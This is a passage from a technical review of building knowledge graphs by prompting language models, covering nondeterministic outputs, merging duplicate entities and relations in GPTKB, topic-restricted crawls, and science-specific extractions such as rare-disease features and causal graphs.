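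A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes much of this variation to the way servers group requests. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round the result of each addition, a different order gives slightly different scores. If two fragments of text have almost equal top scores, this difference can change which one the model picks, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Long answers are more likely to be affected than short ones because they contain more fragments, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026).

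A list of 40 triples is a long answer, and a crawl magnifies any change in it. If one different fragment of text removes an entity from the list, the crawl may also lose everything it could have reached only through that entity.

### Changing the seed, the language or the model

If the results depended on the arbitrary choice of where to start, that would be a serious objection to crawling. On Babylon they did not:

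| What changed between runs | Variation in number of entities | Jaccard similarity | Matches in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| Seed | 0.10 | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| Temperature 1 instead of 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| Model | 0.43 | 0.27 | 49.7% |
| Language, names translated into English | 0.90 | 0.06 | 28.1% |

Runs from different seeds agreed with each other as much as runs from the same seed did, even though the ten seeds ranged from Hammurabi to the little-known goddess Tashmetum. Hu and colleagues, who started from Vannevar Bush, had assumed that the choice of seed would matter little. Deliberately adding randomness also made almost no difference to the agreement, perhaps because runs at temperature 0 already diverge so quickly.

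Language made the most difference. The Turkish crawl found 412 entities, and the Italian one found 11,759 before Giordano and Razniewski stopped it. Machine translation, which can turn one name into several English versions, partly explains the low similarity scores, but it can't explain this difference in size. An expert working on an English graph can't assume that the model would state the same things in Turkish.

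The figures for different models cover only the three models whose crawls ended. Because each model was run twice, these figures probably include some comparisons of a model with itself. Without a topic limit, agreement can be far lower. *LLMPEDIA* compares the first 120,000 subjects that GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 and a DeepSeek model each reached when starting from Vannevar Bush, and the three have only 7.3% of subjects in common. Those crawls all stopped early, so some of the difference comes from which subjects each happened to reach first.

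Giordano and Razniewski did not vary the wording of the prompt. This is a notable gap because the length of a model's answers closely follows the numbers suggested in the prompt.

### Combining several runs

One remedy is to run the same crawl several times and keep only what recurs. Giordano and Razniewski divided nine of the Babylon runs into three groups of three and kept the entities that all three runs in a group had found. This left 689, 564 and 671 entities, well under half the number in a typical run. The rate of matches in meaning was 75% between these smaller sets, compared with 58.3% between single runs.

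They also counted how many of the ten runs contained each triple, word for word:

| Triples found in at least | Babylon | *The Big Bang Theory* | DAX 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 53,320 | 4,631 | 5,999 |
| 2 runs | 20,859 | 1,925 | 2,976 |
| 3 runs | 12,738 | 1,295 | 2,056 |
| 5 runs | 6,532 | 754 | 1,139 |
| 10 runs | 1,160 | 171 | 302 |

About 61% of the Babylon triples occurred in only one run, and 2% occurred in all ten. Some of the one-off triples must be rewordings of others, and merging different names for the same thing would reduce their number. For the published versions of the three graphs, Giordano and Razniewski kept triples found in at least three runs, because the number of triples falls steeply up to three runs and more slowly after that. The resulting Babylon graph is about the same size as one from a single run.

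The filter also removes real knowledge. GPT-4.1-mini described the Celestial Bull, a monster from the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, in only two of the ten runs. It gave the same seven triples both times, but the filter removed them all from the published graph. A triple that recurs can still be false, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every run. The study did not check whether any of the triples were correct.

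For a small topic, ten runs are affordable, and an expert can sensibly use the counts to order the work, starting with the statements that appear in every run. But ten runs of GPTKB 2.0 would cost about $70,000 and take almost two years if done one after another.

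## How different names for the same thing are merged

A crawl collects names, but a thing can have several names and a name can refer to several things. New York City is also called "The Big Apple", so a graph that treats every name as a separate entity will store the city twice, which is a false split. The same graph will store the German city of Munich and the 2005 film "Munich" as one entity, which is a false merge. Researchers call the task of avoiding these errors disambiguation.

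False splits make corrections incomplete. The first GPTKB graph has separate entries for "The Elbe River", "River Elbe", "Elbe River", "river Elbe" and "Elbe". Hu and colleagues noticed that three of them give the river's length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. If an expert changes the length under "Elbe", the other four entries stay unchanged, and a program that looks up "River Elbe" will still get the old figure. A drug with a chemical name and a dozen brand names poses the same problem.

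False merges are harder to repair. If the entry for Munich mixes facts about the city with facts about the film, each triple may be true of one of them, so changing a single triple won't help. A crawl that identifies entities by name alone also queries the model about "Munich" only once, and the answer may concern whichever of the two is more prominent. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) found such a case in GPTKB v1.5. The character Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* has Eliza Hamilton as his wife, but the entry for her describes the historical person. More than 4,000 triples about family relations link a fictional character to a real person in this way.

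### Merging after the crawl

For the first graph, Hu and colleagues cleaned up the names after the crawl had finished. They considered including the existing names in every prompt so that the model would reuse them, but this would have cost far more, and millions of names would not fit in a prompt.

The crawl had produced 788,000 names for relations, with obvious duplicates such as "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf". The clean-up program goes through them from the most to the least frequent. For each relation *r*, it uses an embedding model to find the most similar name among the more frequent relations, and merges *r* into that one if their similarity exceeds a threshold:

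threshold(*r*) = 1.4 × log f(*r*) / log f(top), but at least 0.75 and at most 0.95

Here f(*r*) is the number of times that *r* occurs, and f(top) is the same count for the most frequent relation. Hu and colleagues chose the 1.4 and the upper limit by inspecting small samples. The most frequent relation, "instance_of", occurs 3.1 million times, which gives these thresholds:

| Occurrences of *r* | Result of the formula | Threshold after applying the limits |
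|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 1.08 | 0.95 |

Rare relations therefore merge more easily than common ones, which need near-identical names. This is sensible because a false merge of a common relation damages many triples. The formula affects few relations, since it raises the threshold above 0.75 only at about 3,000 occurrences. The graph has 101 million triples, so fewer than one relation in twenty can be that common. The rest have a fixed threshold of 0.75.

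The rule reduced the relations from 788,000 to 567,000. Hu and colleagues also applied it to classes, the types that appear as objects of "instance_of", reducing them from 103,000 to 4,715. In v1.5, the same kind of clustering reduced relations from 936,000 to 381,000 and classes from 220,000 to 32,000.

The merging process still missed an obvious duplicate. In v1.5, "person", with 1.06 million members, and "human", with 139,000, remained separate classes, so a search for all persons misses more than a tenth of them. If v1.5 kept the original settings, they stayed separate because the formula required a similarity of 0.95 to merge a class as common as "human".

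The clustering made the opposite error when it merged "founder" and "founder of", which point in opposite directions. Similarity between embeddings mostly reflects what two phrases are about, and these two are about the same thing. (Apple, founder, Steve Jobs) and (Steve Jobs, founder of, Apple) are both true, but once both relations are called "founder", the second triple means that Apple founded Steve Jobs. Ghosh and colleagues found the error while looking for symmetric relations, which hold in both directions, as "spouse" does. "Founder" and "author" wrongly appeared among them.

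Another false merge in v1.5 gives the television series *Connections* the method "tt0078588", which is its catalogue number in a film database. Of 50 triples that Ghosh and colleagues could not confirm, nine had similarly dubious relations, probably because of clustering errors. Some drift is likely because each relation joins the group its closest match already belongs to, so a group can grow in small steps until its members no longer mean the same thing.

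### Arranging the classes and removing duplicate people

Merging classes doesn't show how they relate, for example that every enzyme is a protein. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini build a taxonomy, a tree in which each class sits below a more general one. The model first proposed the top levels and scored every class in the graph for generality. Their program then inserted the classes one at a time, the most general first. For each class, it started at the top of the tree, asked the model which branch the class belonged to, moved down that branch and asked again. When no branch fitted, the model rearranged that part of the tree to fit the class in, adding intermediate classes if necessary.

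Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged 64% of the resulting links between a class and its parent to be correct. In a separate test, it picked the same parent over that parent's siblings 70% of the time. A tree with this many errors is risky to search, because one misplaced class puts everything below it on the wrong branch.

Misplaced classes also make totals by branch hard to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues placed 1,000 random entities from v1.5 in its taxonomy and found 60% under humanities, 24% under arts and only 0.2% under science. They take this as evidence that GPT-4.1 organises knowledge around science and technology but mostly knows about culture. Some of the imbalance could equally come from the misplaced classes.

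The first graph merged only some duplicate entities. Comparing every pair among 2.9 million entities would have taken too long, so the program compared only people with the same birth date. It merged two of them if their names had a similarity above 0.85 and 30% of their triples were identical. This method can merge "John F. Kennedy" and "John Fitzgerald Kennedy", but it can't merge duplicate names for rivers or enzymes. It also fails when the model gives two different birth dates for the same person, a contradiction that an expert would want to find.

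Duplicates remained common in v1.5. Ghosh and colleagues counted 112,000 entities that the graph links to another entity through relations such as "alsoKnownAs", and concluded that at least 2% of entities are duplicates. The true share is probably much higher, since this count includes only duplicates for which GPT-4.1 listed the other name.

### Merging during the crawl

GPTKB 2.0 identifies each entity when its name first comes up. Hu and colleagues gave every entity an identifier, a main name, a one-sentence description and a list of other names. Munich the city has the identifier E21335, the description "The capital of the German state of Bavaria" and the other name "München". Munich the film is E854833. Two entities can share a name as long as their descriptions differ.

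Whenever GPT-5.1 states a triple with a named thing as its object, the program goes through up to three steps:

1. It finds the five existing entities with the most similar names and shows them to GPT-5-mini with their descriptions, along with the new name and the triple it came from. GPT-5-mini picks one of the five, answers that none of them fits, or answers that it is unsure. If it picks one, the new name joins that entity's list. If it is unsure, the object stays without an identifier.
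2. If none fits, GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new thing from the triple.
3. The program checks again, this time only among entities with exactly the same name, and shows GPT-5-mini the five with the most similar descriptions. If none of these fits either, the thing becomes a new entity.

The triple usually supplies enough context to tell what a name refers to. In (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich), "Munich" must be the film, because Amalric is an actor. The description of the graph's website in *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) shows how "The Big Apple" came to be a name for New York City. The name first appeared in (Emerald City, contrastsWith, The Big Apple), and New York City was among the candidates.

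The third step handles names that many things share. The finished graph has 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", one per university, so a list of five can easily omit the right one. To test the step's value, Hu and colleagues built a smaller graph without it. Of 100 things that should have become new entities, five were merged into existing ones. For 22 of the 100 merges they checked, the graph held further duplicates of the same thing.

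This method is slow because each decision affects the next. If the program handles "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same time and neither is in the graph yet, both become new entities. An earlier method that works strictly in sequence would need about a year for 38 million decisions. Hu and colleagues therefore group similar names that are waiting for a decision and process only the oldest in each group, unless that name has already come up more than 50 times, because its entity is then probably in the graph. They also skip the model when the same relation and name have occurred together more than 50 times and the name has always led to the same entity. In a check of 100 such shortcuts, all were correct.

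Choosing a model also meant balancing accuracy against cost. On 100 test decisions, GPT-5-mini and the more expensive GPT-5.1 were both right 99% of the time, while the cheapest model, GPT-5-nano, was right 86% of the time. With GPT-5-mini making the decisions, matching and description writing cost roughly $1,250, or about 18% of the total cost of calls.

The method reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities, and it kept apart 132,000 entities that share their name with at least one other. A version of the graph that identifies entities by name alone lists 365 members of the eurozone, whereas GPTKB 2.0 lists 30. The real number is 21, and GPTKB 2.0 lists too many partly because it does not always distinguish a country from its government.

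Merging during the crawl also saves work. Once "The Big Apple" is recorded as a name for New York City, the crawl doesn't prompt the model about it separately, and all later facts go into a single entry. Merging afterwards requires finding the duplicate entries and reconciling the model's answers about each. But false merges also take effect immediately. If the program mistakes a new enzyme for one it already has, the crawl never prompts the model about the new one, and an expert who later separates the two will find little or nothing to put in the second entry.

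### How often the decisions are right

Hu and colleagues checked 400 decisions about entities by hand, 100 of each kind:

| Decision in GPTKB 2.0 | Correct |
|---|---|
| Merged two mentions with the same name | 98% |
| Merged two mentions with different names | 91% |
| Kept apart two entities with the same name | 100% |
| Kept apart entities with different names | 95% |

Averaging the pairs gives the headline figures of 94.5% for merges and 97.5% for splits. The 91% is more useful for judging whether a list of synonyms is safe to use. For relations, 89% of merges and 91% of splits were correct. For classes, 87% of merges and 94% of splits were correct.

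The false merges tend to join things that are closely related. GPTKB 2.0 merges two noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga who lived a century apart. It also treats GSettings, through which Linux programs read and save their settings, as another name for dconf, the system that usually stores them. Scientific fields have many such pairs, like a gene and the protein it encodes. Some of the longest lists of names also look suspicious. The United States has 128 names, which is just about believable, but "Minister of Defence" has 77 and may well combine the ministers of several countries.

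The 95% in the last row is probably too high. Hu and colleagues looked for missed duplicates among the 20 entities with the most similar names, so they could have overlooked a duplicate with a very different name, as they point out. The crawl also chooses its first candidates by similarity of name, so it could miss the same duplicates, such as two names for one drug that look nothing alike.

GPTKB Studio, the browser tool, uses the same method but was less accurate. Giordano and colleagues tested it on narrow topics such as ancient Babylon and the DAX 40, mostly using Llama 3.3 to generate the triples and Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, to identify matches. Of 61 merges, 78% were correct (95% confidence interval 66% to 89%). Of 55 things the model had classified as new, 82% had no match among the candidates.

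Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 78% and 94.5%. One likely cause is the weaker model. Another is the topic, because in a graph about Babylon the nearest candidates for a merge are often different but closely related things. In one run, for example, the model merged "Sonnengott", German for "sun god", into Shamash, a particular sun god. The two figures were also averaged differently. The GPTKB 2.0 figure gives half its weight to merges of identical names, which are easy, whereas Giordano and colleagues weighted each type of decision by how often it occurs. No experiment has separated these causes, so a scientist building a graph of a narrow field should expect something closer to the lower figure, at least with a small model.

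Users can make the tool more cautious by setting a minimum similarity, such as 90%, below which it does not offer an existing entity as a match. It always offers entities with exactly the same name. With a minimum set, 87% of merges were correct, compared with 73% without one, though the samples are too small to be sure of the improvement. The Babylon graph built with the minimum had 1,104 entities instead of about 662, and many of the extra ones are presumably duplicates. This may still be better for a graph that experts will correct, because merging duplicates is easier than separating things that were wrongly merged.

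Either setting is far slower than not merging. The standard Babylon crawl made 2.32 calls to the model per triple, about eight times as many as a crawl that relies on names alone, and it took four and a half hours instead of 42 minutes. However, Giordano and colleagues found no duplicates among 69 pairs of entities with very similar names in the graphs with merging, compared with 4 among 68 pairs in the graphs without it.

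### Using the identifiers that sciences already have

In many sciences, people have already done much of this merging by hand. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains, combines 190 medical vocabularies. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that UMLS lists 17.39 million names for 3.49 million concepts, or about five names each. Each concept has a fixed identifier. If a program could attach the right identifier to every entity in an extracted graph, "aspirin" and "acetylsalicylic acid" would be merged even though the names look different, and graphs from different models would be easy to compare.

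Asking the model for the identifier doesn't work well. *From memorization to generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gives the right code for only about 8% of terms in a standard vocabulary of symptoms and other signs of disease. These codes are arbitrary (tremor is HP:0001337), so a model can only memorise them. Models do better with gene symbols, such as TP53 for "tumor protein p53", because the symbol resembles the name. Pericharla and colleagues consider looking codes up more reliable than training a model to recall them.

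A lookup program chooses among similar names in the vocabulary, so it can't return a term that doesn't exist. *MetaHarmonizer* (Li, Dhal and colleagues, 2026) presents one such program, which chose the right term for 78% to 96% of names in four biomedical tests. In one comparison, it beat a language model used alone by 19 percentage points.

Results depend heavily on the program and the text. Zeng and colleagues ran two widely used programs on 40 short answers from medical exam questions and checked all the links by hand. Only 35.6% of the first program's 180 links and 46.7% of the second's 122 were correct, though some of the rest were just too general to be useful. Both programs can return several links for one phrase. The first returned at least one correct link for all 40 answers, and the second did so for 36. The links also depend on the UMLS release. When Zeng and colleagues replaced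 the 2020 release with later ones, the links changed for over 99% of questions in one exam set. Anyone who attaches identifiers should record which release they came from.

A name can be ambiguous even with standard vocabularies. In *Metadata harmonization from biological datasets with language models*, Verbitsky, Boutet and Eslami (2025) combined several cancer vocabularies and found 154,432 cases in which one name led to more than one standard term. They also trained small language models to turn researchers' own wording into standard terms. The best model's five suggestions included the right term 96% of the time when that term was in its training data, but at most 17% of the time when it was not.

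The most serious problem arises when the vocabulary has no entry for something. *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025) describes a system for Germany's national library that uses language models to suggest keywords and then maps them to a fixed list of subjects. The list had no country names, so the system mapped countries to unrelated subjects, and requiring a minimum similarity did not prevent this. The team solved the problem by adding 109,382 names of people, places and other entities to the list, mapping the keywords to this longer list, and discarding results that weren't on the original one.

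A graph extracted from a model would constantly include entities that existing vocabularies lack. In a sample of 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0, 36.8% were not in Wikidata, and most of those were real. Matching every entity to an existing vocabulary would either delete the missing ones or turn them into something else. It would also hide some of the model's errors, such as treating two enzymes as one. For this reason, Hu and colleagues used no standard vocabulary when they built the first graph.

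A graph can keep its own identifiers, as GPTKB 2.0 does, and also store the matching identifier from an outside vocabulary in a separate field, which stays empty when nothing fits. Two entries with the same outside identifier are probably duplicates, and an expert can check them before merging them.

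## How the graph is confined to one scientific field

GPTKB v1.5, a knowledge graph extracted from GPT-4.1, contains mostly people, films, companies and books. Ghosh and colleagues sorted 1,000 of its entities by field and placed 60% under humanities, two entities under science, and none under health or mathematics. At that rate, about 12,000 of the graph's 6.1 million entities would be scientific, though two is far too small a count for a firm estimate.

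Part of the shortage probably comes from the extraction method rather than the model. The general crawls cover only named entities, which include films but exclude much of what a science studies, such as inflammation or enzyme inhibition. Researchers who want a graph of one field therefore restrict the extraction to that field from the start.

### Writing the schema first

One way to confine the graph to a field is to fix a schema, the list of kinds of things and relations the graph may contain. Parović, Li and Du (2025), in *Generating Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs from Large Language Models*, had a model write both the schema and the contents. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the name of a domain and one human-made schema as an example. For books, it proposed authors, publishers, genres, awards, characters and series, each linked to a book, and added attributes such as a book's ISBN and an author's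 date of birth.

They then filled the schema with three kinds of prompt:

1. For each relation, ask for 20 pairs that satisfy it, such as an author and a book.
2. For each pair, ask for everything else in the schema, such as the book's publisher and genre.
3. For each pair, ask for ten more books that satisfy the same relation, such as ten more by the same author.

The program alternates between the last two prompts. With Llama, the book graph had 309 entities after the first round of completion, then 2,076, 8,120 and finally 26,466.

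The third prompt makes the graph grow and also introduces most of the errors, since many authors have not written ten more books. Parović and colleagues therefore had the model check its own lists. It writes one or two questions about each title, answers each question separately so that one mistake doesn't influence the next answer, and then revises the list. The model consults no outside source at any point. The table shows the effect on graphs from Llama and from Qwen2.5 72B, an Alibaba model, with the figure before the arrow coming from a run without these checks:

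| Graph | Triples | Entities found in Wikidata | Relations that match Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, books | 126,224 → 58,796 | 42.5% → 52.4% | 52.2% → 59.2% |
| Llama, landmarks | 122,591 → 53,254 | 37.1% → 43.2% | 54.8% → 63.1% |
| Qwen, books | 242,489 → 80,274 | 28.1% → 41.1% | 39.4% → 50.0% |
| Qwen, landmarks | 254,553 → 153,472 | 27.4% → 30.9% | 45.3% → 49.8% |

The checks improved every graph, but they were slow. One check took about 40 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the prompt whose answer it examined.

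These percentages understate how many relations are correct, because a relation counts only if its wording matches Wikidata or one of the alternative names listed there. Parović and colleagues checked 180 unmatched relations from Llama's book graph by hand and found 77 wrong, 65 right but worded differently, and 38 right but missing from Wikidata. If that sample is typical, roughly 80% of the relations for books that Wikidata covers are correct. The estimate is loose, because they drew 30 examples from each of the six relation types regardless of how common each type is.

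Quality fell as the graph grew. After the first round, Wikidata contained over 80% of the graph's entities for most types, but the graph still held only a few hundred well-known entities. Parović and colleagues conclude that large graphs of this sort may have limited practical use.

They did not try a science, where one of their simplifications would exclude relations that the graph needs. They require every relation to involve the main kind of thing in the schema, which in their case is books. In a pharmacology schema built around drugs, (aspirin, inhibits, cyclooxygenase-1) would fit, but (cyclooxygenase-1, produces, thromboxane) would not, because neither thing is a drug. The graph would therefore lack the second step between aspirin and blood clotting. A schema for mechanisms would have to drop this requirement.

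The book graph's fixed schema has only six relations, so users don't have to merge hundreds of thousands of relation names. But the schema also brings back availability bias, because the graph omits any knowledge the schema doesn't cover.

### Writing the answers as a program

In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) store a model's answers in Prolog, a programming language in which developers built expert systems that draw conclusions from facts. The user chooses a topic, the number of related concepts to request in each prompt, and the depth. The relations come from a controlled list that depends on the type of topic, and the Prolog file includes the model's explanation of each relation as a comment.

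For aspirin, a short Prolog file could look like this:

```
inhibits(aspirin, cyclooxygenase_1).
produces(cyclooxygenase_1, thromboxane).

lowers(Drug, Product) :-
    inhibits(Drug, Enzyme),
    produces(Enzyme, Product).
```

The first two lines are ordinary triples with the relation moved to the front. The rest is a rule that a drug lowers a product if the drug inhibits an enzyme that produces it. Capitalised words are placeholders. If a user asks what aspirin lowers, Prolog returns thromboxane, although no line in the file states this. When an expert corrects a fact, every conclusion derived from it changes too. But Garrido-Merchán and Puente's published procedure produces only facts, so a person would have to add rules like this one.

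To test the facts, the researchers built a file of nearly 300 lines on each of 25 topics in literature, philosophy and history, such as Plato and the First World War. They compared ten random lines from each file, 250 in all, with encyclopedias and academic sources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 99.2% right, with two errors, and GPT-4.1 got 99.6% right, with one. The method is meant to let experts correct the file, but the study does not report a trial in which they did so.

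The test was easy. For every concept, the program writes one line to state that the concept exists and another to state that it is related to the previous concept. These lines can hardly be wrong, and a random sample will include many of them. The topics are also well known. For comparison, Ghosh and colleagues estimated that the general graph from GPT-4.1 was about 75% accurate.

A second check covered 76 more specific facts, such as years of birth and authorship, from four of GPT-4.1's files. A program compared them with Wikidata and marked 36 as confirmed and 26 as contradicted. It could not check the other 14, mostly because Wikidata did not have them. In 24 of the 26 contradicted cases, the program had looked up the wrong thing, for example the 1948 film of *Hamlet* instead of the play. If those 24 are counted as correct, GPT-4.1 was right on 60 of the 62 facts the program could check,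 or 96.8%.

These files stay on topic mainly because their depth is limited, since the procedure never tests whether a new concept belongs to the field. Greater depth also takes more time and money. With up to 30 concepts per answer, Garrido-Merchán and Puente estimate that a depth of one yields about 900 facts in two minutes for $0.35, a depth of two yields about 25,000 facts in an hour for $10.50, and a depth of three takes 30 hours and costs $325.

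### Keeping a crawl on topic

A crawl can go deeper without leaving the field if the prompt names a topic and tells the model to return nothing for subjects outside it. GPTKB Studio, a browser tool by Giordano and colleagues, works this way. In a crawl about pharmacology, the triple (aspirin, manufacturer, Bayer) could still enter the graph, but a prompt about Bayer should return no facts, so the crawl would not continue from Bayer.

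Users can combine the topic with a schema. They can let the model choose its own relations, show it examples to follow, or restrict it to a fixed list. If a crawl reaches its limit on entities or depth, the tool stops exploring but still finishes merging the names it has collected, so the user gets a usable graph. Users can pause a crawl if they see in the live log that it is going wrong, and resume it with a different model or a larger budget.

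The crawl about Germany, a broad topic, ran for 6.3 days and found 29,423 entities, with 3,217 relations and 2,482 classes remaining after merging. It sped up from about 1,070 triples an hour in the first 20 hours to 2,430 in the last 20. A crawl about Radebeul, a small town near Dresden, ended after two minutes with 41 triples. A crawl about a narrow scientific specialty might also end quickly, either because there is little to say about it or because the model has learned little of it.

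None of the topics in the published evaluation is a science. The closest thing to one is the tool's ready-made graph on AI hardware. Giordano and colleagues don't report how many triples are off topic. The model itself determines what is relevant, but people often disagree about where a field ends. A historian of medicine, for example, would want the facts about Bayer.

A crawl also needs a seed, but *DecompressionLM* (Hong and You, 2026) works without one. It gives a small model only the name of a field and samples 8,192 short lists of concepts, spread evenly over the model's possible answers so that they cover unlikely lists as well as likely ones. The fields were US law, aviation rules, radiology and Git, a tool programmers use to track changes. It links two concepts if they appear next to each other in a list. Because the links don't specify how the concepts are related, the result is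 closer to a vocabulary than to a knowledge graph, but it could supply seeds for a crawl.

Some of the vocabulary is invented. Hong and You took up to 200 legal concepts from each of 21 models and searched for them in a large collection of US court decisions. On average, 27.8% of the concepts appeared in none of the decisions.

They also found that compressing a model, which people do to run it on cheaper hardware, can change how many of a field's concepts it lists. Qwen2.5 7B listed 384 legal concepts uncompressed, 55 after one kind of 4-bit compression and 1,052 after another. Parović and colleagues used 4-bit versions of both their models, so the size of their graphs may partly reflect the compression. Anyone who extracts a graph from a compressed model should record the compression method.

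### Extractions made for a science

The most thorough extraction for a science took its subjects from an existing catalogue instead of finding them by crawling. In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the main clinical features and causal genes of all 10,892 diseases in Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases. The models answered from their weights alone. Using a fixed list of subjects keeps the extraction on topic, ensures that it ends, and covers obscure diseases that a crawl might miss.

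A program then translated the models' wording into the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of clinical features. Three small models voted on each translation, and only unanimous votes counted. In a hand check covering 500 diseases, 2.5% of the translations were wrong.

The models did much better on genes than on clinical features. For the median disease, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 64% of the genes in the reference databases, GPT-4o named 61%, and the four open models named 35% to 50%. All six also named many genes that the databases do not list. For clinical features, the median Jaccard similarity with the reference lists was below 0.10 for every model. On a measure that also gives credit for closely related terms, the two commercial models scored about 0.55. Groza and colleagues suspect that genes are easier because each has one standard symbol, whereas doctors describe the same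 symptom in many ways.

Even so, the lists were useful. Groza and colleagues loaded them into LIRICAL, a program that ranks possible diseases by comparing a patient's symptoms with a database, and ran it on more than 8,000 patient records. With Claude's list as the database, LIRICAL found the right disease about as often as it did with Orphanet's expert-written list, though less often than with the best curated database. When the models diagnosed the same patients directly, the share of cases with the right disease among their first ten suggestions rarely exceeded 10%. Part of the gap between the models and LIRICAL comes from models naming a broad disease group instead of the exact disease, but counting those answers as correct did not close it.

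Some of the apparent errors were valid features missing from Orphanet. Groza and colleagues reviewed 130 features that the commercial models had proposed in parts of the body for which Orphanet listed nothing. Published reports supported 42% of them, another database already contained 27%, and 31% were invalid. A feature's absence from the reference list is therefore weak evidence that the model made a mistake.

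Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-view validation framework for LLM-generated knowledge graphs of chronic kidney disease*, also started from a list, this time of medications, diagnoses and procedures in the hospital records of kidney patients. GPT-4 wrote triples about each term, such as (hypertension, is treated with, ACE inhibitors). No doctor checked the triples. Their average plausibility score was 0.79, but this score comes from comparing embeddings, so false triples can also score well if they resemble medical statements.

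*Agentic Deep Graph Reasoning Yields Self-Organizing Knowledge Networks* (Buehler, 2025) describes a less constrained approach in materials science. It used a model with extra training on the principles of biological and bio-inspired materials. The model answers a question, a program turns the answer into a small graph and adds it to the main one, and the model then writes a new question about the latest additions. In a run on impact-resistant materials, the graph reached 2,180 nodes and 6,290 links after about 500 rounds. In an open-ended run, it reached 3,835 nodes and 11,910 links after about 1,000 rounds and was still growing steadily.

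The model built its graph without looking anything up, but the graph is a poor guide to what the model had learned. The prompt calls for "a creative follow-up question" about "a totally new concept", so the answers mix recalled knowledge with invented ideas. This is reasonable for Buehler's goal of finding new hypotheses. The analysis covers the graph's shape, such as its hubs and clusters, but does not establish how many of its links are true.

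Causal graphs restrict the extraction most tightly, because the researcher fixes both the subjects and the relation. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the model two variables related to Alzheimer's disease and three possible answers: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither. Asking about every pair of *n* variables takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 questions, so ten variables need 45 questions and a hundred need 4,950.

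Models are better at telling which way a causal link runs than whether there is one. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) tested this on networks whose causal links are known. On Alarm, a standard test network about monitoring patients, the model was right on only 52.2% of the questions about whether a link exists. Some of the mistakes are understandable. For example, a kinked breathing tube can affect how blood passes through the lungs, but only by impairing ventilation, so the network has no direct link between the two. A graph of mechanisms has to separate direct from indirect causes, or it will add a direct link from the start of every causal chain to its end.

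Several larger scientific resources look similar but are built from documents. In *Affinage*, Di Bernardo and Cheeseman (2026) used language models to describe the functions of 19,293 human genes, but drew the evidence from published papers. Such a resource is useful for checking an extracted graph.

### What a bare triple leaves out

Aspirin and ibuprofen both inhibit cyclooxygenase-1. Written as triples, the two facts have the same form, and the Prolog rule above implies that both drugs lower thromboxane. But doctors prescribe aspirin, not ibuprofen, to prevent blood clots, because aspirin disables the enzyme permanently while ibuprofen blocks it for only a few hours. A reader who relied on the graph could easily conclude that the drugs are interchangeable.

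The aspirin triple also leaves out cell type, dose and species, all of which affect what aspirin does. Platelets can't replace the disabled enzyme, but most other cells soon make more. Pain relief takes a larger dose than preventing clots. Cats break aspirin down so slowly that a human dose can poison them.

Triples also leave out how strong the evidence is and whether experts disagree. The triple (aspirin, prevents, heart attack) is well supported for people who have already had a heart attack, but experts disagree about whether the benefit outweighs the risk of bleeding for healthy people. Checks on single triples can miss such things too. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not measure whether a relation is out of date, how strong it is, or whether it contradicts another.

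The usual remedy is to attach qualifiers, extra fields that describe the statement rather than the drug. Each statement then needs its own identifier so that other entries can refer to it. *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (2026) gives each statement in its heart disease graph an identifier and a link to its evidence. The statements form a chain from a drug's target, through a biological process, to the patient's outcome.

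With qualifiers, the aspirin and ibuprofen facts no longer look alike:

| Field | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple | (aspirin, inhibits, cyclooxygenase-1) | (ibuprofen, inhibits, cyclooxygenase-1) | (aspirin, prevents, heart attack) |
| Species | human | human | human |
| Conditions | in platelets | in platelets | no earlier heart disease |
| Typical dose | 75–100 mg a day | 200–400 mg | 75–100 mg a day |
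| Duration | life of the platelet | hours | |
| Evidence | measurements in people | measurements in people | randomised trials |
| Disputed | no | no | yes, because of bleeding |

A rule can use the same information. If the facts record how long the inhibition lasts, Prolog can tell the drugs apart:

```
inhibits(aspirin, cyclooxygenase_1, permanent).
inhibits(ibuprofen, cyclooxygenase_1, temporary).

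lowers_lastingly(Drug, Product) :-
    inhibits(Drug, Enzyme, permanent),
    produces(Enzyme, Product).
```

This rule returns thromboxane for aspirin and nothing for ibuprofen. It is still too broad because most cells replace the enzyme, so an expert would add a condition for cell type. Rules make such gaps easy to find because an expert can trace a wrong conclusion to the lines that produced it. Table rows are easier to fill in and read, and they are probably the better starting point for experts who don't program.

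Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, shows that annotated rows can be produced on a large scale, with a dataset of 5.5 million rows about tropical plants, aquatic species and exotic pets. Each row has a trait from a fixed list of 39, a word-for-word quotation from the source text and a confidence label. Wang does not claim that the rows are correct, but readers can compare each value with its quotation.

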